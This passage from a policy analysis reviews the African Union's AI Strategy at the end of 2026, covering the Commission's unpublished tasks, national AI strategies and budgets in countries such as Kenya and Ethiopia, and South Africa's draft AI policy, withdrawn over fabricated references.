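By December 2026, weeks before the end of the Strategy's first phase, the Commission had published little on the tasks that would let outsiders judge its work. In the table, "without public trace" means no announcement or document is known, though the Commission may have begun work it has not made public.

| Task | When due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation Plan | No date | Under way by the Union's own account, but no published text known |
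| Advisory board on AI | 2025–2026 | Without public trace |
| AI Ethics Board | No date | Without public trace |
| Conference on AI safety and security | Every year | Without public trace under that name; a broader AI dialogue took place in May 2025 |
| AI readiness index | No date | Without public trace; still described as planned in May 2026 |
| Monitoring dashboard | No date | Without public trace |
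| AI financing strategy | No date | Without public trace |

The status of the Implementation Plan is unclear. In its April 2025 release, the African Union listed seven kinds of support it was already giving member states "through its five-year Implementation Plan", but gave no date for the plan and no link to it. More than a year later, the African Union's web page for the Strategy offered the text in English and French but did not include the plan among the related documents.

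An internal plan may exist. But the seven items in the release, such as national strategies, retaining talent and public-private partnerships, closely match the Strategy's recommendations to governments, so the release may be describing the Strategy rather than a separate plan.

The contents page of the African Union's May 2024 draft lists an "Implementation Plan" section, with a summary of actions and outcomes. The contents page of the final text has no such section, and the Commission instead had to write a plan later. That change came during Abou-Zeid's term, so Mataboge took over a Strategy without the summary, though she has since had more than 20 months to publish a replacement.

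The nearest substitute for the safety conference is the High-Level Policy Dialogue that the Commission held in Addis Ababa in May 2025 with the Ethiopian government and the Institute for Security Studies. It drew participants from more than 40 African countries, and its closing communiqué declared AI a strategic priority. The dialogue arguably meets the Executive Council's separate request for an African AI conference in 2025. However, its two focused panels dealt with lessons from other regions and with development, governance and cooperation, not the safety and security problems envisaged in the Strategy. The Commission announced another edition for February 2026. In April 2026 the Union's Peace and Security Council, which handles conflicts on the continent, held a session on AI's implications for its work and acknowledged Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as the Union's champion for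 AI and digital health.

Smart Africa created the Africa AI Council in November 2025, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). The Union's infrastructure and energy commissioner sits on Smart Africa's board, alongside 42 heads of state, so Mataboge's office has a link to the council. But the council is not the missing advisory board. It does not answer to the Union's member states through the Executive Council, and nothing in the Strategy gives it the advisory board's duties. Its existence may make a second board harder to justify, particularly under the Union's moratorium on new bodies.

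The findings on the ethics board, dashboard and financing strategy are the most provisional, because they rest only on an absence of evidence. There is slightly more evidence on the readiness index. The African Union entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, updated in May 2026, still lists the index among the mechanisms that "are planned", although the entry summarises the Strategy rather than reporting on its progress.

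The index and dashboard matter more than their modest descriptions suggest, because the Commission has no power to compel governments. Its best remaining way to influence them is to publicly compare which countries have an AI strategy, a budget and a regulator, and let ministers explain the gaps. The 2027 mid-term review will also be difficult if the Commission has published no indicators to refine.

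## How far have member states got?

The AU Commission has no public index of its members' progress, so the best count of national AI strategies comes from outside the Union. A table in the OECD's *AI governance in Africa* names 17 countries that had adopted one by April 2026, a little under a third of the Union's 55 members. The Strategy's annex listed six in 2024, but different people compiled that list, and the OECD's own dates suggest slower growth than the near tripling the two totals imply. By those dates, seven countries had adopted a strategy by the end of 2023: Mauritius (2018), Egypt (2020), Rwanda and Tunisia (2022), and Ghana, Benin and Senegal (2023). The total is eight if Zimbabwe belongs with them.

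The OECD lists Zimbabwe twice, under 2023 and under 2026. The later date is more likely, because *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025), an October 2025 review of 20 countries, placed Zimbabwe among the governments still drafting a strategy. Lesotho also appears twice, as a country that adopted a strategy in 2025 and as one still writing it. If Lesotho is counted and Zimbabwe is dated to 2026, the number of countries with a strategy rises from seven at the end of 2023 to 11 at the end of 2024, 16 at the end of 2025 and 17 in April 2026.

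Other sources disagree about dates, often because they are dating different events. Kimumwe dates Rwanda's policy to 2019, Ghana's to October 2022 and Egypt's to January 2025, when the second edition of Egypt's strategy came out. Nigeria published a draft in 2024, but the OECD counts its strategy from 2025. Yilma and Mutung'u, whose June 2026 article allAfrica republished, say only that "over a dozen" countries have AI policies "of some sort or another". Recent headlines can also make older strategies look new. *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans* (Williams 2026), dated 5 December, covers three countries that were already in the OECD's table.

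The figure of seventeen dates from April and excludes any strategies adopted since. Okolo and colleagues published a later mapping on 25 November 2026 that covers AI strategies, data strategies and data protection laws, and they describe progress as "uneven". Onunwa and Shehu found that about 34 countries, including Chad, Eswatini and Sierra Leone, had released no AI policy or roadmap.

### Did the Strategy cause the growth?

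The Union asked every member to write a national strategy, and ten countries have adopted one since the end of 2023. Some of them would clearly have done so anyway. Ethiopia adopted its policy in June 2024, a month before the Executive Council met in Accra. Nigeria had been working on AI policy since 2022 and held a four-day workshop on its strategy in April 2024. According to Onunwa and Shehu, the UN Development Programme, UNESCO, Meta, Google and Microsoft together gave Nigeria $3.5 million that year to start implementing it. Zambia launched its strategy in November 2024, only four months after the Accra meeting, which is very little time to write one from scratch. It had worked with the Tony Blair Institute, a London-based policy organisation.

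At least one early adopter also helped to shape the continental strategy that other governments would later follow. Egypt, whose own strategy dates from 2020, chaired the African Union's working group on AI.

The evidence that the Strategy influenced national texts is mostly second-hand. The law firm DLA Piper, in *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), describes South Africa's draft as a response to the Union's call to its members and says its timetable followed the Strategy's. The South African government planned to adopt the policy in 2025/26, publish guidelines and rules for high-risk uses in 2026/27, and finish a phased introduction by 2027/28. These dates fit the Union's two phases. But DLA Piper quotes no passage of the draft that credits the Strategy, and it names the EU AI Act, UNESCO and the OECD as the drafters' inspirations. Onunwa and Shehu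 report that Zambia has tied its approach to the Union's AI agenda and that Nigeria has endorsed the continental framework. These accounts show that officials knew of the Strategy and found it useful to mention, but not that it changed what they wrote.

Countries that started late, such as Gabon, are a better test of the Union's influence. *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Gabonese officials and development partners reviewed a draft strategy, dated November 2026, for that period. Because outside partners were again involved, it will be hard even here to separate the Union's influence from that of donors.

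*East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the other draft, a common AI strategy for the East African Community, is before the bloc's ministers. Kenya and Rwanda already have national strategies and Uganda is writing one, while Tanzania and Burundi do not appear in the OECD's table. A regional strategy could give those governments a starting point closer to their circumstances than a plan for 55 countries, but it could also become another document they have to adapt into national policy.

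### Kenya's missing budget line

Kenya has done more than most governments to plan how it will carry out its AI strategy. It launched the strategy in March 2025 and has since published an implementation roadmap. The AU Commission does not appear to have published one for the continental strategy. The Kenyan government put the cost of its strategy at KSh 152 billion (about $1.1 billion) over five years. Onunwa and Shehu treated this as money the government had "committed" and called it one of the largest AI budgets in Africa.

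The cost given for Kenya's AI strategy was an estimate, and Kimumwe found no dedicated allocation for the strategy in the 2026/27 national budget. The budget gave the whole ICT sector KSh 8.6 billion, mainly for broadband, digital skills and putting government services online. Spread evenly, the strategy would cost KSh 30.4 billion a year, so the entire ICT allocation would cover about 28% of one year's cost.

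Kenya may still be spending money on the strategy's aims despite the missing budget line. Most of the KSh 152 billion is for infrastructure, and some of the broadband money may pay for cables that the strategy calls for. Williams reports that the strategy and roadmap include a target of more than 100,000 kilometres of optical fibre by 2027, with the current phase extending the network from the 47 counties to 1,450 sub-counties. Private investment could help too. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, pledged $1 billion for Kenyan projects including a data centre, nearly as much as the strategy's estimated cost. But that pledge, made before the strategy existed, was for commercial infrastructure and would not pay for regulators or for training in village schools. Without a budget line, Kenyans also cannot easily tell which public spending belongs to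 the strategy.

Kimumwe believes most other African governments have not costed their plans at all. Senegal is an exception. The figures below come from Onunwa and Shehu, apart from Kimumwe's check of the Kenyan budget.

| Country | Sum | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | KSh 152 billion (about $1.1 billion), 2025–2030 | Estimated cost; no dedicated line in the 2026/27 budget |
| Senegal | 26 billion CFA francs (about $46 million), 2024–2028 | Estimated cost |
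| Ethiopia | 1.13 billion birr (about $7.7 million), July 2025 budget | Allocation to the state AI institute, up 42% in a year |
| South Africa | R98.5 million, 2025/26 | Allocation for AI and digital research |
| Mauritius | Rs 25 million, 2025/26 | Allocation for AI in the public sector |
| Zambia | K8 million (about $335,000) | Allocation for rules, training and awareness |

Ethiopia's allocation is less than a twentieth of what Kenya's strategy would cost each year, but it is more impressive because the Ethiopian government put it in a budget and gave it to a named institution. Egypt's strategy, one of the most developed on the continent, suggests possible sources of finance, but neither it nor Nigeria's includes any budget lines.

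Some governments have built AI systems all the same. Egypt has developed Karnak, an Arabic language model that its civil servants use to process documents. Nigeria launched a model in 2025 that handles Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English. Ethiopian courts are testing an AI system. These projects match Abou-Zeid's hope for AI that reflects African languages and needs. Nigeria's also shows that a government can produce a useful model without a proper budget for its strategy, at least while partners are paying.

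### South Africa's withdrawn draft

South Africa has more AI researchers and companies than almost any other member state, but it still has not adopted an AI policy. The Cabinet approved a draft for public comment, and the communications department published it on 10 April 2026. The draft proposed an AI commission, an ethics board, a regulator, an ombudsperson and an "insurance superfund" to compensate people harmed by AI. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it on 26 April.

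News24's *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) reported that at least six of the draft's 67 references were invented. Its reporters could not settle the status of every entry. One reference cited an "AI Policy Journal" for which they could find no evidence. Others attributed articles to real journals, such as the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, whose managing editor confirmed that it had published no such piece. The department at first spoke of "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the policy's substance. But in his withdrawal statement, carried in SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), Malatsi said the failure had damaged the draft's credibility and that the most plausible explanation was AI-generated citations that nobody had verified. The formal withdrawal followed in the Government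 Gazette of 12 June, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

At a parliamentary hearing in May, the department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, said that two suspended officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT while editing the policy. They had not disclosed it at the time. She also traced the references to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish, but would not confirm that the fictitious ones came from it, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. The Chilean explanation is hard to believe for the examples that News24 published, because four of the five invented titles are about South Africa. The admissions concern editing and references, and don't establish that ChatGPT wrote the policy itself, although some commentary implied that it did.

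Asked at the hearing whether the government had the expertise to lead policy in such a fast-moving field, Malatsi replied, "The truth of the matter is we don't." He appointed an unpaid panel of seven experts, chaired by the computer scientist Benjamin Rosman, to review the next draft, which the department remained responsible for writing. South Africa's need for volunteers to check its AI policy suggests that the Strategy's request that every member state write one is much more demanding than it first appears.

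The new draft soon fell behind schedule. In May the department planned to publish it for comment in January 2027. In July it also changed the approach, so that the government would issue guidelines and leave individual sectors to write their own AI strategies (van Rooyen, 2026, *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy*). By September Malatsi was promising only to bring a draft to the Cabinet by the end of the financial year in March 2027 (Schutters, 2026, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*). He insisted that he had given "very, very robust" feedback on the original from the first version on. That feedback evidently did not cover the references, as the headline of an article that month is the quotation "We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography" (Whitehead, 2026).

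*South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported in October that public comment will begin only after the Cabinet has seen the draft. The department still says it aims to finalise the policy in the 2026/27 financial year. That seems unlikely if consultation cannot start until about the time that year ends.

After visiting Silicon Valley in November 2026 with a delegation of about 300, President Cyril Ramaphosa then gave his government 90 days to produce a second document, a national AI action plan, which puts the deadline at around 20 February 2027. *President gives govt 90 days to develop AI action plan* (Mzekandaba, 2026) lists the plan's four priorities: better public services, investment in data centres and computing, South Africa's own AI capabilities, and preparation for risks such as cyberattacks and job losses. A small team led by the Presidency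 will coordinate the work across government, clear obstacles and report on progress. According to the Cabinet, the plan must also assign responsibilities, explain how start-ups will get funding and propose investment partnerships (SAnews, *Cabinet backs AI drive to boost economic growth and service delivery*, 2026).

The government's plan for using AI could be more useful than its policy for governing it, because Ramaphosa has asked for measurable targets and firm deadlines. But Mzekandaba found it unclear how the two fit together. On the current schedule, the government will finish the plan before the public has commented on the policy.

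### Split responsibilities in Rwanda and Ethiopia

Countries that have adopted a strategy still have to decide who carries it out. In Rwanda, a Responsible AI Office in the ICT ministry leads implementation, the utilities regulator writes ethical guidelines, and the cybersecurity authority oversees data protection. In Ethiopia, the state AI institute coordinates the work and develops standards, while the innovation ministry oversees policy. The communications regulator, the health ministry and the central bank each handle AI in their own fields. Kimumwe fears that such arrangements will lead to conflicting priorities and power struggles.

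Some division of responsibility is unavoidable, because a central bank knows more about automated lending than an AI office does, and a health ministry is better placed to judge a diagnostic tool. Onunwa and Shehu see Ethiopia's set-up as a strength and rank the country joint first with Egypt, partly because its AI institute reports directly to the prime minister and so has political backing. It is more worrying that the institute also builds AI systems, including one for detecting breast cancer, and so helps set the standards for its own products. Its closeness to the prime minister also makes it a poor substitute for the independent oversight that the Strategy recommends.

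### Obstacles that most governments share

In March 2026 the OECD, the French development agency and the British foreign office brought officials from 12 African countries together in Nairobi. The participants described many of the same difficulties. Computing hardware is expensive and hard to obtain, skilled people emigrate, and government data is often incomplete or incompatible. Projects that work as pilots later fail for lack of money to maintain and retrain the systems. Foreign aid, which pays for much of this work, is shrinking, and finance ministries have trouble justifying spending now on benefits that may take years to appear.

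Onunwa and Shehu had reached similar conclusions about budgets five months earlier. They were especially critical of monitoring, since most of the strategies they reviewed lack indicators or a system for reporting progress. Egypt's is an exception, with targets for one, three and five years. Ghana's mentions indicators but has no clear reporting structure, and Ethiopia's policy has neither. The Union will therefore have little national data for its 2027 mid-term review, even if the Commission publishes an index in time.

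Their scores are a better guide to how much activity surrounds a country's AI policy than to whether the policy works. They rated each country out of 24 on twelve criteria, and gave credit for consultations, workshops and announced investment as well as for laws and budgets. Kenya and South Africa both received 19, but much of Kenya's score came from the KSh 152 billion, and South Africa's draft collapsed six months later.

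### New AI laws or better use of old ones?

No African country in the review had a general AI law in October 2025. Mauritius came closest, with rules from 2021 that cover only automated investment advice. Kenya and Ethiopia have since proposed AI laws, and Morocco is drafting one, although it is not among the 17 countries the OECD lists as having an AI strategy. Yilma and Mutung'u criticised the Kenyan and Ethiopian bills for following Europe too closely, but a prior question is whether these countries need a separate AI law yet.

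Most African countries already have laws on data protection, consumer rights and cybersecurity, and the OECD argues that strengthening these is often more feasible than writing new legislation. Existing regulators would keep their responsibilities and gradually learn to examine AI systems. This is close to the Strategy's own advice. Kimumwe disagrees, and wants countries to work towards AI-specific laws that define the technology clearly and in context, along with oversight bodies with secure funding and a clear mandate.

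His evidence partly supports the OECD. He points out that many data protection authorities lack money and independence, and a government that will not fund one regulator is unlikely to fund a second. A new law would also take years, while an existing authority could act on some complaints now.

But old laws leave gaps. Data protection law does little when a system causes harm without processing personal data. DLA Piper's questions about the South African draft suggest other gaps, such as how fully a company must explain an automated decision, when a human must step in, and how developers and users share liability. A regulator cannot simply invent the answers. The OECD's approach is the better starting point for most of the Union's members, with narrow rules like those in Mauritius where a regulator has found a specific gap. Kimumwe's case is stronger in countries such as Kenya, where investment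 is arriving quickly and a bill already exists, provided the next budget includes money to enforce it.
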